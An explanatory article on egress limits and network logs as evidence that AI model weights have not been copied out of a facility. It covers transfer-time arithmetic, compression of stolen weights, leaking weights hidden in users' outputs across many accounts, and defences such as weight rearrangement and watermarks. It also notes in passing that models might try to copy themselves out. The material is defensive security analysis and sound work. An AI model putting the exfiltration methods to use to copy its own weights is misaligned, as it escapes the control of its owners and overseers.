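# Outbound bandwidth limits and network logs as evidence that AI model weights have not been copied out

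## What a limit on outbound data is meant to show

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program for using them can run the model. The weights of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, take up terabytes (trillions of bytes), while a long written answer to a user takes up a few thousand bytes. Because of this difference, a facility that holds such a model can restrict how much data leaves, keep a record of what did leave, and argue from either that no full copy of the weights has gone out. Network engineers call data that crosses a boundary outward "egress", so the restriction is usually called an egress limit.

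The weights file is worth stealing because most of the expense comes from producing it. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and algorithmic know-how. A thief with the weights skips all of that. According to RAND, the thief would still need computing power to run the model, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, which the thief might work out from the weights themselves. The owner's monitoring and account bans don't apply to the stolen copy.

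Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged on the same disks, so the owner cannot discover the theft by taking an inventory. An integrity check does not reveal it either, because it only shows whether somebody has altered the file. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly; it cites a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Those leaks became known because the copies turned up in public. If a thief keeps the copy private, the owner has to look for evidence in the data leaving the network.

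### The counting argument

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, notes that weights can leave a data centre only physically, on something like a hard drive, or through the internet connection. Limiting how much data can leave by each route therefore limits how much a thief can take. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack.

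Suppose that at most B bits crossed all the outward routes combined during some period. B bits can take at most 2^B different values, so they can single out one file from at most 2^B candidates. No more than B bits of the weights therefore left in that period, however the data was encrypted or packaged. This is also true however the attacker broke in, which is the main attraction of a limit. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking an AI company to get its weights, from stolen passwords to bribery, and an ordinary defence has to anticipate each of them. A limit on outbound data still holds after most of these attacks have succeeded, as long as the attacker has not also compromised the limit.

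The argument requires a boundary that covers every path out, an accurate count of the data crossing it, and a limit smaller than a usable copy of the weights. Each of these conditions is harder to meet than it sounds.

A complete boundary contains every copy of the weights and limits every route out, including radio signals and drives carried out in pockets. RAND points out that a second, less secure copy elsewhere defeats an otherwise comprehensively secure system. The boundary also has a start date, because metering does not count copies that left before it began.

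The byte count is accurate only if the meter records everything that passes and nobody can change its reading. Even then, a sender can hide information in things the meter doesn't measure, such as the timing of messages.

People are most likely to go wrong when comparing the limit with the size of a usable copy, because that copy can be much smaller than the file on disk. RAND advises owners to assume that a thief needs only 4 bits per weight, since models stored at that precision still perform decently. It adds that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to give dangerous capabilities, and recommends treating the effective size as at most a tenth of the actual size. A recipient who already has a similar model may need even less data. The amount that can be copied out also grows over time, so a limit of B per year allows 10B in a decade.

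Once the total outbound data exceeds the size of a copy of the weights, it can no longer rule out theft, but it doesn't show that theft occurred. A popular service can reach that point quickly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the normal flow in and out of data centres that serve models is often hundreds of gigabytes per day.

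### A model of 3 terabytes

The calculations from here on use an imaginary model with 3 trillion parameters. Each parameter takes one byte, so the model's file is 3 terabytes (TB), or 24 trillion bits at 8 bits per byte. This size is plausible, since Karvonen wrote in 2024 that models could already have trillions of parameters.

File sizes are usually given in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, and published work on this subject has made mistakes with the factor of eight between them. RAND suggests a server that may release 400 kilobytes (KB) per hour and equates this with about 100 bits per second. The correct figure is close to 900 bits, or about 110 bytes, per second. Rinberg and colleagues describe a 1 TB model with "1000Gb" of daily traffic and say that a thief could remove it in about a day. That is correct if Gb means gigabytes, but in gigabits, the normal reading, it would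 take eight days. Neither mistake undermines the argument around it, but anyone setting a router to a published limit should check the conversion first.

### Caps, budgets and logs

Three different controls go by the name of limiting or watching egress, and they support different claims.

A rate cap sets a maximum number of bits per second. It only delays copying, because without a limit on time, any amount of data can eventually get out. Under RAND's cap of 400 KB per hour, the 3 TB file would take about 850 years to leave. Under a cap of one gigabit per second, it would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. Knowing that a facility has a rate cap is therefore almost useless without knowing the number.

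A volume budget sets a maximum total over a stated period, such as 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, which is 30 GB for the 3 TB model. The same gigabit line could send 30 GB in four minutes, after which nothing more may leave until the budget renews. Quotas for each person are convenient for staff, but the counting argument needs a single budget for all data crossing the boundary, because individual quotas can add up to much more. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take 600 GB a year, which is a fifth of the 3 TB model and twenty times the 1 percent aggregate ceiling that RAND suggests in the same passage. If one also applies RAND's tenfold discount for compression and partial copies, the intruder needs only 300 GB, which the quotas would allow in six months.

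A network log records traffic but does not block it. One common kind, the flow log, lists the sender, recipient, time and size of each transfer, but not its content. A typical entry might show that one server sent 40 GB to an unfamiliar address between two and three in the morning. A cap or a budget limits how much data could have left, while a log records how much did. A facility with a generous cap and a reliable log may therefore be able to show that far less than a full copy of the weights went out, which it could not show with the cap alone.

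The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts that finish before any human can intervene, thefts that take days or weeks, which give a response team time to act, and thefts that take months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value before the copy is complete. An owner therefore tends to want a cap low enough that a theft would take at least days, and a log good enough to reveal a theft that takes days or weeks before it finishes.

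### From a blog post to a draft standard

The idea took its present form in early 2024, when Greenblatt (2024) argued in *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising* that capping total uploads might protect model weights even after intruders had taken over the servers. His reason was that weights are far larger than nearly all other secrets. He expected that others already knew the basic idea. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the same proposal under another title, he gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to get past the building's physical security.

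RAND's report followed in May. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a system at each level can probably stop. Much of the industry now uses these levels as shorthand. The definition of level 5 is weaker, requiring only that someone could "plausibly" claim that the system stops most attacks by that level's attackers. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and controls on outbound data are stricter at higher levels.

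| Level | Attackers it should stop | What RAND's benchmark asks of logs and outbound limits |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | A log of which account accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | A log of all sensitive interactions that accepts new entries but no edits |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, insiders | An output limit, for example 1% of the weights' size per year, as one of three ways to let staff work with the weights |
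| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on all connections together, for example 5% per year; logs that the hardware protects from editing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

The SL3 figure of 1 percent covers one kind of research access, while the SL4 figure of 5 percent covers every connection the protected system has, including customers' traffic, so the higher figure is not a looser limit. RAND gives both numbers only as examples and says that the SL4 threshold needs more research. The 32 experts it interviewed also disagreed about whether limits work. RAND reports a "heated debate" in which some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with ordinary business, and others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

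In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place, as one of more than 100 measures aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. In March 2026, a cross-industry task force published a first draft of requirements for security level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft makes a physical limit on outbound bandwidth the last barrier, which should hold when detection fails. It acknowledges that the owner needs some other control if the outputs that must cross the boundary are not much smaller than the model.

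### Thieves, and operators who want the copy to leave

Nearly all of this work is about owners who want to prevent their weights from being copied out. RAND says it focuses on measures for AI companies to adopt themselves. The draft standard covers threats from foreign intelligence services, disloyal staff and AI models that might try to copy themselves out. Rinberg and colleagues assume that an attacker has taken over the servers that answer users. In each case the owner chooses the meters, wants accurate readings, and would harm itself by falsifying them.

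An outside inspector has to consider that the operator, meaning the company or state body that runs the facility, may want a copy to leave. For example, a company may have promised a regulator that a model will stay in one country, or a state may have promised other states not to pass a model to its military. The arithmetic is the same, but the operator drew the boundary, bought the meters and keeps the log, and it may have sent a copy away before the inspector arrived.

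Some rules that make sense for a company protecting its own weights could also help it evade an inspector. RAND allows intentional copying of the full weights if several people, including a senior executive, approve it. Thiergart and colleagues would send any transfer too big for the bandwidth limit out on encrypted physical media, and would let the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the facility. An honest company needs such provisions, if only to set up a second data centre, but a dishonest one could use the copying and transfer rules to send the weights abroad and the accreditation rule to certify its own compliance.

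Little has been written from the inspector's side. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses Greenblatt's upload limits mainly as an analogy for limits on the links between groups of chips, which would make it hard to join them into one large training run. How strict a limit must be depends on its purpose. A link so slow that each exchange of training data takes 10 hours might well deter distributed training, but a model that can be copied out in 10 hours is not secure. The paper also warns that many verification mechanisms would face major hurdles against years of overt subversion, and a determined state operator could attempt this.

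Outsiders find a lab's security hard to judge even when nobody suspects bad faith. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3, which is enough against criminals but not against states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the newspaper's account of the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own risk report in August had placed state attackers with novel chains of software exploits outside the scope of its current safeguards, so the company and the outsiders roughly agreed. An inspector who has to rule on a disputed copy cannot count on a similar admission and, without access to the meters, has no value for B to use in the argument.

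## Calculating how long a full copy takes to leave

The time a thief needs to send out a copy depends on the size of the copy and the speed of the connection:

T = S × f / R

T is the transfer time in seconds, and S is the size of the weights file in bits. The factor f is the fraction of that size left after compression, and R is the outbound rate, in bits per second, that the thief can actually use. For the imaginary 3 TB model, the formula gives these times:

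| Outbound rate | Full file (3 TB) | Compressed 4 times (750 GB) | Compressed 16 times (188 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 15 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 6.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 25 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 28 days | 6.9 days | 1.7 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 278 days | 69 days | 17 days |

The rate falls by a factor of 100,000 from the top row to the bottom, while the strongest compression in the table shrinks the copy by a factor of 16. An owner who can work with a very low cap therefore has room for a large error in the compression estimate, unlike an owner who needs a gigabit line for customers.

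Anyone who relies on the calculation should set R to the full cap, because a thief could use all of it. A thief who wants to blend in with customers' traffic might use only 1 percent of a gigabit line, which is 10 Mbit/s, and need four weeks, but a less patient one would finish sooner. A line's advertised speed shouldn't be used in place of a cap, because the real speed can be much higher. In *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, vcruz305, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that a machine advertised at 538 Mbit/s sustained 7,828 Mbit/s. At that measured speed, the 3 TB file would take 51 minutes to move instead of the 12 hours implied by the advertised speed.

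### Adding up the sites

A company that serves a model to the public usually keeps copies of the weights in several data centres. A thief with access to all of them can take a different piece from each and join the pieces afterwards, so the rates add up:

T = S × f / (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)

Suppose twenty sites each hold the 3 TB file and have an outbound cap of 10 Mbit/s. Leaking the file from one site would take 28 days, but a thief who controls all twenty can send 200 Mbit/s and copy out the whole file in 33 hours. Splitting the model so that each site holds only a twentieth doesn't slow this thief, because each piece also takes 33 hours to leave. To make a full copy take 28 days again, the owner has to limit the twenty sites to 10 Mbit/s in total, or 0.5 Mbit/s each.

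A cap quoted per site, or per server, therefore means little until one knows how many of them hold weights.

### Published and estimated model sizes

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download, publish their models' parameter counts. *Kimi K3*, a description by the Beijing company Moonshot AI of its main model, gives 2.8 trillion. In July, Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called the model the largest open-weight model so far and reported that Alibaba would soon release Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The French company Mistral released a model with 1 trillion parameters in October, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

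OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their main models, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) does so from models' answers to about 1,300 factual questions, many very obscure. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor museum by reasoning, so to answer correctly it must have stored the year in its weights, and larger models have room for more such facts. Among 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

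| Model | Parameters | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Published |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | Announced by the developer |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | Published |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) | Estimate with 90% range |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2) | Estimate with 90% range |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3.0 trillion (0.9 to 9.6) | Estimate with 90% range |
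| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | About 10 trillion | Unconfirmed leak |

These ranges are wide but may still be too narrow for the largest models, because only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters. Refusals to answer also distort the estimates. The method puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters and the older Opus 4.6 at 1.3 trillion. Li attributes the lower estimate for Opus 4.8 to more frequent refusals, not a smaller model.

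The estimates have also changed a lot. *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show*, a critique of the first version of Li's paper, quotes 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Opus 4.6. The current version of Li's paper roughly halves the first figure and cuts the second to less than a third. The critics accept that factual knowledge predicts size, but think Li overstated how well it does.

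The evidence for the GPT-6 Astra figure is weaker still. An online leaker claimed it before the model's release, and *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, repeated the claim. The article compares the figure with 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which is itself an estimate.

Someone who has only an outside estimate of a model's size should calculate with the low end of the range, because a smaller file takes less time to copy out. At one byte per parameter and 10 Mbit/s, the range of size estimates for Claude Fable 5 gives transfer times of 10 to 104 days.

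### Storage formats and smaller copies

The file size also depends on how many bits the developer uses for each parameter. Sixteen used to be normal. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters and takes up 1.09 TB, or nearly 9 bits per parameter. *Kimi K3*, a guide from Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, gives 1.56 TB for Moonshot's newer model, or 4.5 bits per parameter. The newer model has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2 but needs only 1.4 times the disk space.

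Moonshot got there by storing most of the weights in 4 bits and, in the later stages of training, teaching the model to tolerate the rounding. Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, a design that splits most of the model into many sub-networks ("experts") and uses only a few for each token. Rounding the experts' weights does little harm. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) tested 4-bit storage on a 125-billion-parameter relative of Qwen3.8 and found that rounding only the experts raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at most 0.4 percent. Most of the damage from rounding came from a small group of other weights, 2 to 3 percent of the total, which a thief could leave at higher precision.

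RAND's 4-bit assumption is therefore no longer pessimistic, since a leading developer now ships its own model at about that size.

This also makes compression multiples misleading. "Sixteen times smaller" means 1 bit per parameter if the original used 16, but only 0.28 bits if the original was Kimi K3 as released. It is safer to count bits per parameter directly and write the formula as

T = N × b / R

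where N is the number of parameters and b the bits that the thief sends for each. The imaginary model starts at 8 bits, so the two compressed columns in the first table stand for 2 bits and 0.5 bits.

Several groups have published smaller versions of Kimi K3 for people with less hardware, and these give an idea of how low b can go for a model of about that size. In the table below, vcruz305 published the 330 GB copy and Unsloth published the others. Agreement is the share of cases in which the copy and the original rank the same next token first.

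| Copy of Kimi K3 | Bits per parameter | Agreement with the original | Time to leave at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 GB, as released | 4.5 | 100% | 14 days |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 90% | 8 days |
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 79% | 5.5 days |
| 330 GB | 0.9 | 74% | 3 days |

The smallest copy disagrees with the original about one time in four, but its test scores are fairly close to the original's. vcruz305 reports that both scored 94.5 percent on HumanEval, a programming test. The copy scored 92.5 percent against the original's 96 on AIME, a mathematics contest, and 79.5 against 85 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. These are one person's measurements of a method that vcruz305 has yet to publish, though anyone can download the file and check them. The agreement figure comes from different texts than Unsloth's, so the last two rows of the table are only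 roughly comparable.

At these sizes, the quality of a compressed copy depends partly on the skill of whoever made it. Unsloth found a perplexity of 2.6 for its own 594 GB copy and 54.6 for another public copy of 619 GB. The original model scores 1.5, and lower is better. A failed attempt to compress a model to 1 or 2 bits per weight is therefore poor evidence that a better attempt would fail.

A model probably can't be compressed below a certain size without losing factual knowledge. Li cites research suggesting that language models can store 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter. If a model has filled that space, a copy with 1 bit per parameter must lose many of those facts. Skills such as reasoning and following instructions seem to compress much better. The results for Kimi K3 roughly fit this, with the biggest loss on the exam that depends most on knowledge. The size of a usable copy therefore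 depends on what the thief wants it for, and a thief who wants the model for programming or hacking can use a smaller copy than one who wants everything the model knows.

Compressing the file takes a thief little time compared with a transfer of several days. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* describes a conversion of the whole model, with the experts at about 2.5 bits, that needed no sample data and took 35 to 40 minutes on a single server with eight graphics processors. QuantTrio reports no test scores for the compressed model, so its quality is unknown.

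If the recipient already has a nearly identical file, the thief can send only the differences. When vcruz305 added a text template to a 39.4 GB piece of the model, the upload software detected the unchanged parts and sent only 395 KB. This is an extreme case because the weights had not changed, and a newly trained version would differ in far more places.

### Compression when the thief decompresses only once

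All of these copies come from people who want to run the compressed model, so they need a format that a computer can unpack quickly and repeatedly while the model is answering. A thief has to unpack the file only once, can use a great deal of computing power to do it, and can then train the restored model a little further to repair the damage from compression.

In January 2026, researchers concluded from tests that attackers could compress model weights from 16 bits per parameter by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss.

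The method cuts the weights into short runs and uses k-means, a clustering algorithm, to find a limited set of typical patterns among them. The thief sends the list of patterns once, then sends only the number of the best-fitting pattern for each run. With 256 patterns for runs of eight weights, for example, each run takes 8 bits, or 1 bit per weight. The recipient looks up the patterns to get approximate weights, then continues training on ordinary text.

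The team tried this on two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They compared it with AQLM, an established method for making compressed copies that people want to run.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU, thief's method | MMLU, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% | 50.7% |
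| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% | 34.0% |

A model with random weights scores about 26 percent, so compressing the smaller model to 1.15 bits with AQLM made it useless, while the thief's method kept nearly all of its ability. This supports the argument that a thief can compress a model more than a user can.

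The larger model did much worse. At 1.5 bits per parameter, only an 11-fold reduction, Qwen2-7B lost about half of its advantage over random weights and scored below the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model. A thief would have done better to take the smaller model at 2.03 bits, which scores 55.5 percent and takes up less than a third as much space as the compressed Qwen2-7B. At 3 bits, the new method had no advantage over AQLM.

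Part of the gap may arise because the team gave the smaller model 1 billion tokens of extra training to repair it and the larger one only 50 million. A well-funded thief would train longer, so the results for Qwen2-7B probably understate what is possible. But they don't support the claim of "minimal" losses at 16 times, and the team did not test this model at that level.

The top of the range is based on different evidence. For Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, the team reports very accurate compression down to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would make the weights 160 times smaller. It measured accuracy as the average squared difference between the original and restored weights, and did not fully test what the restored model could do because it lacked the computing resources.

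There is reason to be wary of the number, because an accurate copy at 0.1 bits per weight would require extremely strong patterns among the weights. If weights were independent random draws from a bell curve, any code using b bits per weight would, by information theory, leave at least 2^(−2b) of their variance as error. That is 0.4 percent at 4 bits, 25 percent at 1 bit and 87 percent at 0.1 bits. Real weights are not independent, and a clever code can exploit the patterns among them. A small average error in the weights is also weak evidence about the quality of the model's answers, because some weights matter far more than others.

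The newer copies of Kimi K3 make the lower end of the claim look more plausible than the team's own results for Qwen2-7B do. At 0.9 bits per parameter, vcruz305's copy is about 17 times smaller than a 16-bit version would be, and it works without a thief having to repair it. It is less than 5 times smaller than the file Moonshot released, though. RAND's rule of a tenth of the actual size would put the imaginary 3 TB model at 300 GB, or 0.8 bits per parameter, which is close to what people have now shown in public. Planning for 0.5 bits, as in the 16-times column, adds some margin. Nobody has yet shown a large model working at 0.1 bits.

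### Theft through user accounts

The same team also modelled a thief who has taken over the servers but cannot open a connection of their own. This thief hides pieces of the weights in the answers that the service sends to customers, and collects them through a large number of accounts. The transfer time in days is then

T = N × b / (accounts × bits per account per day × hidden share)

The team based its estimate on GPT-4, assuming 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 28.8 trillion bits in total. It set an upper limit of 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, because it thought more would be easy to notice. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, about 30 KB. Up to a tenth of this can be hidden data.

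At these upper values, the thief collects 600 megabytes a day and needs 6,000 days, more than 16 years, to get an uncompressed copy. Compressing the weights 32 times, to 0.5 bits per parameter, cuts the time to about 188 days.

The team also assumed a 0.1 percent chance each day that the owner discovers the theft. The chance of finishing a copy that takes T days before the owner discovers the theft is then 0.999^T. Compression raises that chance from 0.2 percent to 83 percent.

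Images, voice and video give the thief much more data to hide the weights in. The next table gives the results of the same formula for the team's four kinds of service, with the chance that the thief finishes unnoticed in brackets.

| What each account receives per day | Data | Uncompressed copy | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 KB | 6,000 days (0.2%) | 188 days (83%) |
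| The same and one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days (89%) | 3.7 days (99.6%) |
| The same and 30 minutes of voice | 30 MB | 5.9 days (99.4%) | 4.5 hours (over 99.9%) |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours (over 99.9%) | 7 minutes (over 99.9%) |

A single image a day makes the theft about fifty times faster, a larger speedup than compression provides. The team's summary that compression cuts the time "from months to days" is accurate for the service with images. For text alone, compression cuts the time from years to months.

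These results depend heavily on the inputs, and the team calls them order-of-magnitude estimates. With 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, the compressed copy would take 51 years to leave through text. The daily chance of discovery is little more than a guess. If it were 1 percent, the chance of finishing the 188-day theft would drop from 83 to 15 percent, while a thief who can use images would still have a 96 percent chance of success. The model also keeps the daily chance of discovery the same however many accounts the thief runs, a limitation the team acknowledges. A real thief would have to trade speed against the risk of discovery.

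Assuming compression to 0.5 bits per parameter also favors the thief. People have roughly demonstrated 1 bit per parameter for Kimi K3. At 1 bit, the imaginary model with 3 trillion parameters would take 625 days to leave through text, with a 54 percent chance of finishing. Many owners would have replaced the model by then.

The calculation shows that letting only text cross the boundary would make copying the weights out much slower. The team suggests separating the servers that hold the language model from the systems that assemble images and voice for users. Only the language model's output would then cross the boundary around the weights, and a full copy would again take the time given in the first row.

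### Making the weights harder to steal

A bandwidth cap limits R. The team also looked for ways to change the weights so that a copy is larger, less useful, or easier to trace.

The team also tried to make weights harder to compress, with little effect. Compression exploits similarities between different parts of the model, so they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with an added penalty on these similarities, calculated for each weight matrix as the sum of the squared covariances between different rows. After 100 million tokens of this training, a copy of the same accuracy needed 3 to 10 percent more data. The measurements were noisy, and the gains were clearest at low bit counts. An increase of that size would lengthen the theft through text from 188 days to between 193 and 206.

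Periodically rearranging the weights looks at first like a stronger defense. Suppose a thief can send 10 Mbit/s and the owner changes all the weights every hour. The thief gets 4.5 GB of each version and needs pieces from 667 versions to cover the 3 TB file. The copy is worthless if those pieces don't fit together.

The owner has to do this without altering the model's answers. The attention layers determine how strongly each word in a text affects the others. Two of their weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, affect the model's output only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K. The owner can pick any invertible matrix O and replace W_K with O W_K and W_Q with (O⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q. The new product, W_Qᵀ O⁻¹ O W_K, equals the old one because O⁻¹ and O cancel, although all the stored numbers may have changed.

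The thief can also exploit the fact that the product stays constant, using standard singular value decomposition to bring pieces from different hours into nearly the same form. The team tested whether a little training could remove the remaining differences. It inserted one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B into the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B and recovered useful weights within tens of training steps. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder. The team also tried adding noise to the weights, which made the thief's reconstruction nearly 50 percent less accurate and lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 percent. However, the team expects that a capable attacker could filter the noise out.

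Rearrangement makes theft harder, but nobody has measured how much harder for a full model. It also depends on the thief being unable to keep an old version. The scheme wipes the processors' memory at each change, but a thief who controls a spare disk inside the facility can save one complete version there and send it out slowly, without having to piece together parts of different versions.

The team rates watermarks highest. They help the owner trace a stolen copy but don't change the transfer time. The team encoded the time and the data centre or server in a 128-bit message, then embedded it by making very small changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer. This took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor. The team could still read the message without errors after further training on 1.2 million tokens. An owner could therefore give each server its own mark and learn from a recovered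 copy where and roughly when it leaked.

The test covered ordinary further training, not deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Heavy compression could also erase it, since rounding tends to wipe out small changes, and a thief with a slow connection has a strong reason to compress the weights. A watermark also doesn't help while the stolen copy stays private. Watermarks are even less reliable for an outside inspector, because the operator that adds them can leave them out of a copy it sends away itself.

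## Working out how much data must leave in normal use

An owner can't set the cap below the normal traffic that customers and staff need, or the service would slow down or stop. That traffic includes more than answers to users.

| Outbound traffic | Rough size | Does it have to leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 2 bytes per token | Yes |
| Images, audio and video | 1.5 MB for an image, 1.2 GB for half an hour of video | Only if the service offers them |
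| Logs | About ten times the answers, if they include prompts | Alerts and summaries do; the rest can stay |
| Administration | Small | Yes |
| Backups | A backup of the weights is a full copy | No, if the backup store is inside the boundary |
| Weights for other sites | 3 TB per copy | Yes, but not through the capped line |

Sending the weights to a second site once would use up 100 years of a 30 GB annual allowance. A cap high enough to allow that transfer would be too high to protect the weights, so the transfer needs a separate route.

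Traffic also varies during the day. If the busiest hour carries three times the average, a fixed cap high enough for that hour leaves about two-thirds of the allowed bandwidth unused on average, and a thief can use it without slowing down any customer. The standard remedy is a token bucket (unrelated to text tokens). It adds to an allowance at a steady rate, up to a maximum, and every outgoing byte uses some of that allowance. With 100 GB added per day and a maximum of 20 GB, a busy hour can use more than 20 GB, but no day's total can exceed 120 GB.

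A thief who used all the outbound bandwidth would cut off every customer, and somebody would notice. The amount a thief can take without being noticed therefore depends on the spare bandwidth rather than the total limit. But noticing only helps if staff can react before the whole copy has left.

### A book for everyone on Earth

Greenblatt's proposal, in the version Redwood Research published, depends on a guess about how much text a model generates before its owner replaces it. He thought a company's best model might generate about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters.

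Greenblatt's argument is economic. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for dividing a training budget between model size and training text, a developer uses about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If customers ran far more tokens through the model than it was trained on, the developer would have done better to spend more on training a better one. He therefore expected use to be at most 10 or 100 times the training text, and possibly much less than it. Also, most tokens in use are prompts, which the model reads but doesn't generate.

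The comparison with the weights then comes down to one ratio:

total output ÷ size of weights = (tokens generated per parameter × bits per token) ÷ bits per parameter

Greenblatt imagined GPT-6 writing a short book for every person alive. He put GPT-4 at 1 TB after compression and assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters, which makes GPT-6 100 TB. Eight billion books of 100,000 tokens each come to 800 trillion tokens. If compression could get each token down to 0.1 bits, which he called optimistic, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth the size of the weights.

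An owner could then cap the model's lifetime output well below the size of the file. But RAND's tenfold reduction removes that margin, because the thief then needs only 10 TB, exactly as much as the books take up.

Greenblatt gave 25 percent odds of a strong guarantee at low cost. He also gave about 60 percent odds that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful defense even without such a guarantee. He said he was not a security expert and had spent perhaps 30 to 50 hours thinking about the subject.

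### Token volumes in 2025 and 2026

Greenblatt's guess about volume has held up better than his guess about size. Google's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, handled 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a year later, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. OpenAI's API handled 6 billion a minute in October 2025, according to OpenAI (2025).

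Google's *Q4 earnings call* describes its token figure as direct use by customers, so it excludes the company's own products. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* reports that Google was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025, about four times what the API alone handled at the time.

These counts include prompts as well as answers. Usage on a marketplace for AI models suggests that answers make up about 10 percent of tokens, though the share surely differs between services. If it is 10 percent for Google's API, the API now sends out 4.6 trillion tokens a day, or about 830 trillion in six months, which is roughly a book for every person on Earth.

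In June 2026, The American Bazaar quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as putting the world average at about 100,000 tokens per person a month. That is the length of Greenblatt's book, though Altman's figure presumably includes prompts. The figure can only be rough, because it implies a smaller total for the whole world than Google had already reported for itself.

Models have not grown as much as Greenblatt assumed. If the unconfirmed leak about GPT-6 Astra is accurate, the model would be 10 TB at one byte per parameter, not 100 TB. Even at 0.1 bits each, 830 trillion tokens would take up 10 TB, more than three times the size of the hypothetical 3 TB model. Several models share Google's traffic, so the ratio for any one of them is lower, but the original calculation's comfortable margin no longer exists.

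Developers have also found that a smaller model can often match a larger one by reasoning for longer before it answers. This weakens the economic argument, because a smaller file can serve the same customers. The effect is limited because the extra reasoning doesn't have to be sent out of the building.

An estimate from early 2026 put output at 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day, for models that are also 1 to 10 TB in size. It was based on Google's figure of about 1 quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. A tenth of that, at 2 bytes per token, is 200 TB a month or 7 TB a day, which is 700 GB a day for each of ten data centres. The number of data centres was a guess. Because Google's volume had doubled between May and July, sixteenfold growth over eight months was then assumed.

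The API's volume only slightly more than doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, which suggests that growth rate was too high. But if text traffic grew as the API did up to the third quarter of 2026, each data centre would still send 3.2 TB a day. Without compression, one day of a data centre's normal text traffic would therefore be about the size of the 3 TB model.

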